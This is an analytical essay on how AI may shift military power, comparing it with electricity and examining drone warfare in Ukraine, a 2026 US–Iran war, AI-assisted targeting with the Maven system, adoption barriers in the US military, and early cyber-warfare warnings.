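Many scholars compare AI with electricity because both have uses in almost every part of an economy or an armed force. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) calls AI an enabling technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, a submarine or a tank. AI can steer a drone, interpret images or help a commander plan a battle. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, uses image recognition to analyse drone video, a task much like labelling holiday photographs.

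Horowitz argued that if armed forces mostly adapt commercial AI, rivals can copy one another quickly and being first will bring little advantage. He compared this to the competition in steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century. If the most important systems instead come from secret military research, the first country to build them could keep its lead for longer. His main example was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, which had no obvious commercial equivalent. That example looks weaker now that general models can help plan both a company's deliveries and an army's supply convoys, though a military version still needs more protection against hacking and deception.

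The article dealt with narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. It mentioned AGI only briefly, and Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country could get so far ahead that others would not catch up in time. But in a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he wrote that an algorithm able to work in many fields and write other algorithms would give its first owner a substantial advantage. So one of the best-known advocates of the comparison with electricity doubts that it applies to AGI.

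### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, turned the comparison into a theory. They start from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology: one that keeps improving, finds uses in many industries and needs complementary inventions to pay off. Steam power, electricity and computers qualify. Aircraft engines do not, in their view, because they have too few uses. When a general-purpose technology reaches armed forces, Ding and Dafoe expect a "general-purpose military transformation" with three features:

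- Breadth: the technology improves many military tasks, and its effect comes from the total rather than from one weapon.
- Delay: the largest effects come decades later, because forces need new equipment, skills and organisation.
- Indirect gains: civilian industry becomes more productive, so the country can make more and better weapons.

Early forecasters expected electrical weapons, not this breadth of uses. One publication in 1889 imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. Armed forces instead got telephones, radio, searchlights to guard harbours, and electrical systems that let a ship's heavy guns fire together under central control. In the First World War, the British used radio intelligence to track German submarines.

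Even specialists who correctly expected electricity to be important in war misjudged which uses would matter. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", according to the 2021 draft of *Engines of Power*.

The draft also dates the delay for radio, starting from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900 and a patchy global network by 1914, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, 50 years after Hertz. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to do so fully. Senior officers disliked it because a captain within radio range could receive orders from shore.

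These dates somewhat overstate the delay. The air force could not have put radios in aeroplanes before the first powered flight in 1903, so its own delay was at most 35 years. The draft also dates the army's electric firing of guns from the electrically powered "miniguns" of the 1950s, which were quite different from the naval firing systems of the 1870s.

Technologies that are not general-purpose can also take a long time to adopt. Navies needed more than twenty years to learn to use aircraft carriers. Submarines, which Ding and Dafoe chose as their contrasting case, spread faster. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. As adoption-capacity theory suggests, how long the delay lasts probably depends partly on how much a force has to reorganise.

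The indirect military gains from electricity are the hardest to measure. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. American industry built more than 250,000 in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe attribute this partly to electrified mass production. This seems right, but governments also supplied money, labour and guaranteed orders, and nobody knows how many aircraft steam-driven factories would have made. Similarly, a country could gain military power from AI without its soldiers using any, if AI helped its factories design and build weapons more cheaply.

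### Britain, Russia and the industrial dependency hypothesis

Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis holds that a general-purpose technology most benefits militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Civilian firms have more uses for the technology, so they employ most of the skilled people and set the technical standards. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army also had to give up direct current in its coastal forts, because commercial utilities had moved to alternating current and running a separate system cost too much. Ding and Dafoe therefore disagree with the view that commercial technologies should narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries if they spread quickly, as in one of Horowitz's scenarios.

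Ding and Dafoe test the hypothesis by comparing Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which did not. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Russia's forces used some electrical technologies effectively. Their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. In 1904, during the war with Japan, they jammed the radio signals of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. The Russian military also paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Yet at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 of them. Russian industry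 had relied on foreign transformers and measuring instruments and could not replace them once the war cut off imports.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to argue that Russia's poverty and generally worse-run forces are less likely to explain its failure with electricity. Submarines needed only a small group of specialists, and Russia seems to have roughly kept up in them. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea during the war. In the Baltic, Russia's Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships, while British submarines sank 15.

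This comparison has three weaknesses. Britain had only a small flotilla in the Baltic, so the figures do not show that the two navies were nearly equal. Submarines ran on electric motors under water, and Russia depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines, so submarines do not clearly count as a technology outside electrification. The telephone was not advanced technology in 1914, so an army with only 25 of them may have suffered from bad planning as much as from weak industry.

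A country with a weak electrical industry whose forces used electricity well in many tasks would count against the hypothesis. Japan comes close. Its industry was small and relied heavily on imports, but in 1905 its navy used radio effectively to find and destroy a Russian fleet at Tsushima. A country with a strong industry whose forces lagged for a long time, as the US Navy did with radio, would also count against it.

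Ding and Dafoe could reply that Japan succeeded in only one use, as Russia had with jamming, and that a strong industry is necessary but not sufficient. Both replies are reasonable, but if every counterexample is treated as an isolated success, no evidence could refute the hypothesis. A fairer test would list the military tasks in advance and count how many each of a dozen countries electrified. The hypothesis is plausible but has not yet been tested this way.

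### Why factories waited decades for the benefits

The delay is best documented in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how, before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and owners built factories with many floors around the engine (History News Network).

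Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Factories then changed in three steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft.
3. They gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

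Engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work and spread a factory over a single floor only once each machine had its own electric motor. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to David (1990). By 1929 they made up about 78 percent of capacity. Devine reports that output per hour of work grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. His figures also show that output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. The assembly line, which manufacturers were adopting at the same time, also contributed to these gains. Engineers of the time thought better factory organisation mattered more than the energy that motors saved.

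Some of the delay in electrifying factories was sensible, because in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners had little reason to replace factories that still worked. Armed forces face a more severe form of this problem, because a submarine designed around a human crew may serve for 42 years. Much like a mill owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts, a staff that uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings has added a new technology without reorganizing its work.

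Ding and Dafoe use this history to suggest when AI might have its largest military effects. American electrification took off about four decades after the main inventions. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s, so on the same timetable these effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They offer this as a conditional estimate, and the 2021 draft notes that adoption may be getting faster in general.

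The estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. Four decades from the beginning of AI research in the 1950s ended in the 1990s. If AI is instead a late stage of computing, armed forces already have many of the networks and digital records that it needs. The history of electricity is a poor basis for predicting a particular decade, although it is good evidence that reorganisation takes time.

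### Whether AGI would speed up its own adoption

The main objection to predicting a long delay is that AGI, unlike a dynamo, could do much of the learning and reorganising that slowed adoption in the past. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. Some argue that adoption would be rapid because highly capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while competition would push everyone to use them. Others argue that it would be slow because regulation, legal liability and public opposition would remain however capable the systems became, and robots and factories would still take time to build.

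Evidence on the adoption and effects of AI is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But in a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Research in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. These results are weak evidence about AGI because they concern systems much less capable than today's agents. The programmers' mistake is still a good reason for armed forces to measure the benefits of AI rather than rely on users' estimates.

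Sarma and colleagues add that a lack of economy-wide gains so far is consistent with both views, so it should not change anyone's mind.

It helps to separate the causes of past delays, because AGI would affect some much more than others:

| Cause of delay | Past example | What AGI might do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few specialists | Electricians left the US Army for better pay | Supply expertise on demand | People who can check its work |
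| Finding the best use | Factories took decades to give each machine a motor | Design and simulate many options | Trials against a real opponent |
| Old equipment | Owners kept factories that still worked | Design cheaper replacements | Money, materials and time to build |
| Resistance from leaders | US naval officers opposed radio | Make a better case for change | Someone with the power to order it |

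The US Navy's experience with radio is a problem for the objection. The officers who resisted radio understood very well that it would reduce their independence. The 2021 draft quotes a political scientist who concluded that it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders to force the change. An adviser, however intelligent, could only have recommended those orders.

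These remaining steps could limit how much AGI speeds up adoption. Suppose, using invented figures, that adoption takes 20 years, with 12 for learning and reorganising and 8 for legal approval, procurement, production and training. If AGI made the learning and reorganising ten times faster, adoption would still take 9.2 years, and it would take 8 years even if AGI made them instant.

Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that the 8 years are not fixed either. AGI could draft contracts, help run factories and train soldiers, and governments can waive rules in an emergency. Trust is harder to speed up this way, because a force would be unwise to rely on an AI system's own advice about how widely to deploy it. People or independent systems would have to check that advice, and methods for doing this are still imperfect.

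The forty-year delay would probably be a poor guide to AGI, but a delay of several years still seems likely for uses that need new equipment or new command arrangements. Planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations could change much sooner than fleets. AGI could also weaken the industrial dependency hypothesis. If it could do engineers' work, a country would need fewer engineers of its own, and access to chips, electricity and trustworthy models would matter more. A country that rented its models from abroad might lose access to them when war began, much as Russia lost its supply of transformers.

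### What the two analogies predict

Nuclear weapons and electricity suggest different futures because they worked in different ways. One bomb could destroy a city without much change to the air force that dropped it. Electricity improved many tasks, and most of them needed other changes before the benefits appeared. If AI follows one pattern or the other, forecasters should expect different things:

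| | If AI resembles nuclear weapons | If AI resembles electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Large effects soon after the first working system | Effects that build up over years or decades |
| Visibility | A test or an attack reveals the capability | Small gains across many units and industries, which rivals struggle to measure |
| Who benefits | The few states that can build it | Forces with skilled people, strong civilian industry and a willingness to reorganise |
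| First-mover advantage | Large until a rival builds its own | Small for the inventor, larger for whoever reorganises first |

The difference in first-mover advantage comes from how long adoption takes. Suppose one country gets a new model six months before its rival but needs ten years to adopt it widely, while the rival needs seven. The rival finishes two and a half years earlier. If the model, like a bomb, needed almost no adoption, the first country would keep its six-month lead. If AI spreads like electricity, a forecaster should pay less attention to who has the best model and more to how quickly each force changes.

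Even slow change is dangerous when states cannot easily see what their rivals are capable of, so electricity is a less reassuring comparison than it may seem. Horowitz warned in 2018 that states that struggle to measure a rival's AI progress might assume the worst.

AI need not follow the same pattern in every military use. Software that could disable an enemy's network on the day of its release would be closer to a bomb in how quickly it took effect, though its owner would try to keep it secret. AI for supply planning looks much more like electricity. Which pattern AGI would follow depends mostly on how much reorganising it could do for its owner, which nobody has yet observed.

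War can also shorten the delay. The US Navy resisted radio in peacetime but adopted it fully under the pressure of the First World War, and British aircraft production grew enormously over the war's four years. A forecast based on how quickly factories adopt technology in peacetime will probably overestimate the delay for a country fighting for survival.

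## Drones in Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

Drones are the best-documented recent case of a digital technology moving from a niche to the centre of a war. Before 2022 most armed forces used them to watch the enemy, or to strike opponents with weak air defences. By September 2026 Ukraine attributed about 70 percent of Russian casualties to drones. Iran, whose air force could not compete with the American one, used drones that year to help close the Strait of Hormuz. Drones have not brought a quick victory in either war, and people still fly most of them.

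### What experts expected before 2022

The United States flew armed drones for years over countries that could seldom shoot them down, and many officers doubted that this experience would apply to a war against a capable enemy. In 2013 General Mike Hostage, head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, called the Predator and Reaper drones useless in contested airspace. The drones were slow and depended on a radio link, and a Reaper cost tens of millions of dollars. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian tanks and guns in 2020, but sceptics could reply that Armenia's air defences were mostly old.

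The US Army was also reluctant to buy more drones. Steckler quotes Major General Michael Lundy, who ran its aviation centre in 2016 and worried that too many unmanned aircraft would take resources from manned ones.

The sceptics correctly predicted that drones would not survive, but they misjudged the military role of drones because they had expensive ones in mind. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, found that Ukraine lost about 90 percent of the drones it flew in the first five months of the war, and that a small quadcopter lasted about three flights. Losing an expensive drone such as the Reaper after three flights would be a serious loss, but a drone that costs a few hundred dollars is useful even if it works only once.

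### How drones spread through Ukraine's forces

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using video from a camera in its nose, usually straight into the target. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the next year. The defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. In 2026 its procurement agency signed contracts for 300 percent more drones than the year before, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), though the number delivered may differ. Steckler puts daily use at roughly 9,000 drones.

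Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian officials first resisted FPV drones, and later drones on fibre-optic cables, because both seemed low-tech. Soldiers at the front wanted them anyway, and the alternative was to lose more ground. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it can now do so in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a product fails, his unit stops using it. War sped up adoption by making the harm from delay obvious and by giving manufacturers quick, honest feedback. The drones' low price also mattered, since no military could try out and discard new helicopters this way.

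In September 2026 Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses at 46,230 killed or severely wounded. Drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or 71 percent, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The ministry says it has video of every drone casualty. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, and the total for all causes is a Ukrainian estimate that outsiders cannot check. The exact share is therefore uncertain, although few observers doubt that drones now cause most casualties on both sides.

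Russian casualties have not risen in proportion to Ukraine's use of drones. The monthly casualty figures from h.ua stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September. Ukrainian forces made more than 257,000 verified strikes in October, about 2.5 times as many as in January, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). If the casualty rate of the first 25 days of October held all month, there were about twice as many strikes per casualty as in January. Drones may be hitting more vehicles, antennas and other drones, or Russian soldiers may have become better at hiding.

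UNIAN also reports figures from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch. His units flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November and hit 188,145 targets, so most missions did not hit anything. They killed or wounded 50,289 soldiers, at what he said was a cost of $1,050 per casualty. That figure probably leaves out many of the missions, because the total it implies averages about $120 per mission, and some drones carry a guidance module that alone costs $300.

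Drones have greatly changed tactics in Ukraine. They watch and attack anything that moves in a zone that a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September reached 20 kilometres. He also said that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. A Ukrainian tank platoon commander told Reuters that tank battles like those he remembered from earlier in the war were now almost impossible (*Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting*, 2026).

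### How each side answered the other's drones

| Weapon | Countermeasure | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | Jamming of the radio link | Fibre-optic cables, and software that finishes the attack if the link fails |
| Long-range drones that navigate by satellite | Jamming of satellite signals | Cameras and motion sensors that help the drone find its own way |
| Propeller-driven Shahed drones | Cheap interceptor drones | Faster, higher-flying jet-powered drones |

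A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives the pilot's commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind it, so it has no radio link to jam. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Russia began using these drones in 2024, before Ukraine did.

The competition over long-range drones followed a similar course. Russia now builds the Iranian-designed Shahed itself and launches hundreds in a single night. Ukraine's interceptor drones multiplied quickly from January 2026 and considerably weakened these attacks, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026). Russia turned increasingly to jet-powered drones. An adviser to Ukraine's president says one model, the Geran-5, has reached 1,000 kilometres an hour, and Fakti.bg's *Why Can't Ukraine Shoot Down 90% of Russian Jet-Powered Drones?* explains that electric interceptors struggle to match jets' speed and altitude. On 2 December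 Russia sent about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in five hours, according to UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones*.

The length of a cycle depends on what has to change. Engineers can switch radio frequencies or update software within weeks. Countering jamming with fibre-optic cables, and interceptors with large numbers of jet-powered drones, took closer to a year. This is a rough estimate, since Russia had flown some jet-powered drones before interceptors became common. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Brovdi as saying in September that a better drone sometimes appears before the purchase of the previous one is complete. A forecaster who judged any of these devices by its first successful months would have expected too much of it.

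### How much autonomy is in use

AI does less in Ukraine's drones than the phrase "AI-powered drone" suggests. Steckler found that all the unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and some need a whole crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The most useful AI function is terminal guidance, which keeps a drone flying towards its pilot's chosen target after the link between them breaks. A Ukrainian company sells a module for this for $300.

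Steckler cites a 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a drone costs $500 without the navigation module and $800 with it, and the share reaching targets rises from 15 to 75 percent, the cost per arrival falls from about $3,300 to about $1,070. A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and the accuracy of these strikes remained low. The novelty is mostly the low price, since American weapons have had similar functions for decades.

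One Ukrainian interceptor uses AI to detect, track and chase other drones, which is easier in open sky than telling a soldier from a farmer. Russia uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, but the analyst Rob Lee says their automatic target recognition makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). In January, the head of one drone company called progress on swarms "overstated". On 30 November, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, said autonomy still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

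Small drones have little room for computers or batteries. The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on the processors a drone can carry than in the laboratory. The general models that improved so much in 2026 run in data centres, and a jammed drone cannot connect to one. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence about how quickly armed forces adopt cheap digital weapons, but weak evidence about what highly capable AI would do in battle.

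### What each side achieved in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The main campaign ended with a ceasefire on 8 April, after 39 days. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), and Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region.

By the usual measures of air power, the campaign went very well for the United States. JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, reports in *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting* that American forces eliminated 82 percent of Iran's air defences and 85 percent of its defence industrial sites. Iran shot down two manned American aircraft in 38 days, whereas the United States lost 42 in the 43 days of the 1991 Gulf War. Foreign Affairs, which also counts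 damage on the ground, reports at least eight aircraft destroyed or damaged, several radars hit and seven service members killed.

Iran's drones proved hard to eliminate. Iran launched more than 2,000 in the first four days, or about 500 a day, and then roughly 70 a day over the remaining five weeks. The bombing and Iran's need to save weapons probably both contributed to the drop. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck every factory making Shaheds. Even so, US intelligence officials reportedly thought up to half of Iran's drones might have survived, according to Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026).

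Defending against Iran's drones was expensive. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot missiles in 16 days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. The missiles cost about $5.8 billion, at $3.4 million each, while all 4,400 Iranian drones cost about $154 million, at $35,000 each. This comparison exaggerates Iran's advantage, because many Patriots were aimed at ballistic missiles, and the radar or oil terminal an interceptor protects can be worth far more than the interceptor. But the United States had no cheap drone defences in the field when the war began, four years after Russia invaded Ukraine. It had turned down Ukraine's offer of help and later had to ask for it.

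In April, the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) announced that the campaign had eliminated 97 percent of Iran's naval mines and ended its ability to make long-range drones. Iran nonetheless used drones, missiles and mines to close the strait to most traffic. A June agreement collapsed, and in July President Trump declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). By 4 December, neither side had obtained what it wanted. Iran's government was still in power, a US blockade had redirected 163 vessels, and ships near the strait were still coming under attack, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

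### AI in the choice of targets

In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, confirmed that his forces were using AI to sift data. He said that it could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

He did not name the software, but reporting identifies it as the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, which human analysts check. Maven then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike each target, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Anthropic's language model Claude lets users ask questions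 about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

In earlier exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours against Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Steckler cites a US intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

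Yet 13,000 strikes in 39 days is only about 330 a day. If the official's figure is right, finding targets stopped being the main limit soon after the war began, and aircraft, munitions and the supply of targets worth hitting mattered more. In the war's second week, Trump reportedly said there was practically nothing left to strike. The bombing campaign did not bring down Iran's government, even though AI had removed one limit on it.

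Speed also contributed to a mistaken strike. On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 123 children. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarising a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible for years. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that planners had little time to check and that some relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

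No published evidence shows that an AI system chose to attack the school. People had made the underlying error years earlier. But a staff that approves a thousand targets in a day has less chance to notice such an error and is more likely to rely on software to detect it. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed.

### Precise mass and its critics

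Michael Horowitz calls the combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". Advanced militaries used to buy a small stock of expensive guided weapons and a large stock of cheap, inaccurate ones. Commercial sensors, chips and software now make accuracy cheap, so even a poor country can afford many guided weapons. Steckler agrees that precise mass decides operations in modern war. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu sees the start of "hyperwar", in which AI and autonomous systems speed up decisions until humans can barely follow. But Ukraine is still training tens of thousands of pilots, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

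Stephen Biddle, who had argued that technology alone could not explain the Gulf War, argued in 2023 that new weapons had brought gradual change in Ukraine and that an attack's success still depended mostly on how well each side prepared and fought. He pointed out that armies in the world wars had also lost tanks at terrible rates and had adapted by dispersing, digging in and using cover. Much of the evidence since then on battlefield results supports him. Forces News' *Ukraine's battlefield evolving and new report outlines learnings* describes long stalemates that recall the First World War. Artillery is still at the core of Russia's offensive power, according to Euromaidan Press, though Ukraine has greatly reduced Russia's rate of fire. During 2026 Ukraine regained the advantage in drones and resumed some small armoured attacks, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate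 Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* judged that neither side could yet manoeuvre on a large scale.

Biddle's case about tactics looks weaker than it did in 2023, because drones have since become the main cause of casualties and driven most tanks out of assaults. Horowitz is right about the tasks that cheap, precise weapons now perform, but Biddle is closer to right about whether they decide wars. Still, nobody knows how Ukraine would have fared without drones. A soldier told Steckler that his unit was holding its position only because of its drone pilots. If his unit is typical, drones may have prevented a Russian victory, a decisive effect that a map of the front line would not show.

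The war with Iran fits this pattern. Conventional aircraft did most of the damage, and cheap weapons helped Iran deny the United States its aims. Iran also benefited from its position beside a narrow strait that normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. A country without such a target nearby would gain less from the same drones.

### Eight barriers in the US military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, published his study of autonomous drones and AI adoption for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026. He draws on his service and on interviews with officials, companies, academics and people with experience in Ukraine. For each of his eight barriers, he considers what would happen in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

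| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry powerful computers | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one armed drone | Speeds up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of an old drone | Among the first to fall |
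| Industrial challenges | Batteries, rare earths and basic chips come largely from China | Output rises, but missing components stay missing |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter flew a year after its contract, then took six more to clear for operations | Speeds up, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting in 2024 because he was unsure of it | Stays difficult |
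| Human oversight | Pilots waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

Steckler's most detailed example is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental unit that paired them raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army nevertheless continued the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea. He concludes that the military resists a new method at first but, once committed, refuses to drop it even when it fails.

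The Pentagon's Replicator programme ran into several barriers at once. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Most were Switchblades, drones that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget of its own, so the services made it use their existing contracts, and units received no new doctrine for using the drones.

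Steckler expects war to weaken most of the barriers, but possibly too late. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, even though the aircraft was decades old and Ukraine was fighting for survival. He would keep some barriers, including testing, because he argues that soldiers will not use systems they have no reason to trust. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent.

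The study is more convincing as a list of obstacles than as a forecast, because Steckler does not measure how much delay each barrier causes and many of his examples are Army programmes that went badly. He does report one clear success, the LUCAS, an attack drone that a very small American company copied from the Shahed. It was used in combat over Iran less than a year after a contract in summer 2025. He also accepts that software is easier to spread. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates from Palantir's growth figures that it had perhaps 80,000 a year later. A forecast based on autonomous drones would therefore be too pessimistic about how fast the military would adopt an AI system that works at a desk, but reasonable for anything that needs factories, training areas and new units.

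### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Ukraine had set up a separate drone branch in 2024, two years into the war, and Russia followed. The American command should begin work more than three years after Ukraine's. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule, which the project's leaders issued on 30 November:

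- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and personnel.
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start its work.

The president can create the command himself, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with weaker purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress looked doubtful in early December. The memo says that without legislation the defense secretary can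 delegate powers he already has.

Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. He called the longbow a new technology, but the English had already used it to win at Crécy in 1346, and archers needed years of practice to use it well. Vincent adds that France won the war. Hegseth was more careful about Ukraine, saying that its lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a force needs a system built for adapting, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

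A headquarters that opens on time would be only modest evidence of adoption. Carrying out the Army's orders of 1 October 2026 would be better evidence. Under those orders, Army staff must fit autonomous systems into at least six existing types of unit, add drone and robotics specialists where applicable, and give priority to fielding several kinds of system by fiscal year 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). In 2028, an observer could check whether those units have the equipment and specialists, and whether they take the drones when they deploy.

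## Cyber operations in tests and in war

Before 2022, many experts underestimated cheap drones and overestimated cyberattacks. Cyber operations break into an enemy's computers to steal information or disrupt what those computers run. Officials and authors have warned for decades that such attacks could disable a whole country, but none has come close. AI is now acquiring the necessary skills faster than its testers expected, so the warnings may still come true.

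### Decades of warnings

The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, who said in 2012 that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and black out large parts of the country, which he called a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Two years earlier, in their book *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake had imagined an attack that threw the United States into chaos within 15 minutes. The political scientist Thomas Rid disagreed, arguing in 2012 that no cyberattack had ever been an act of war and that so-called cyberwar was sabotage, espionage or subversion.

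Each side could cite real attacks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but for six hours at most. In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

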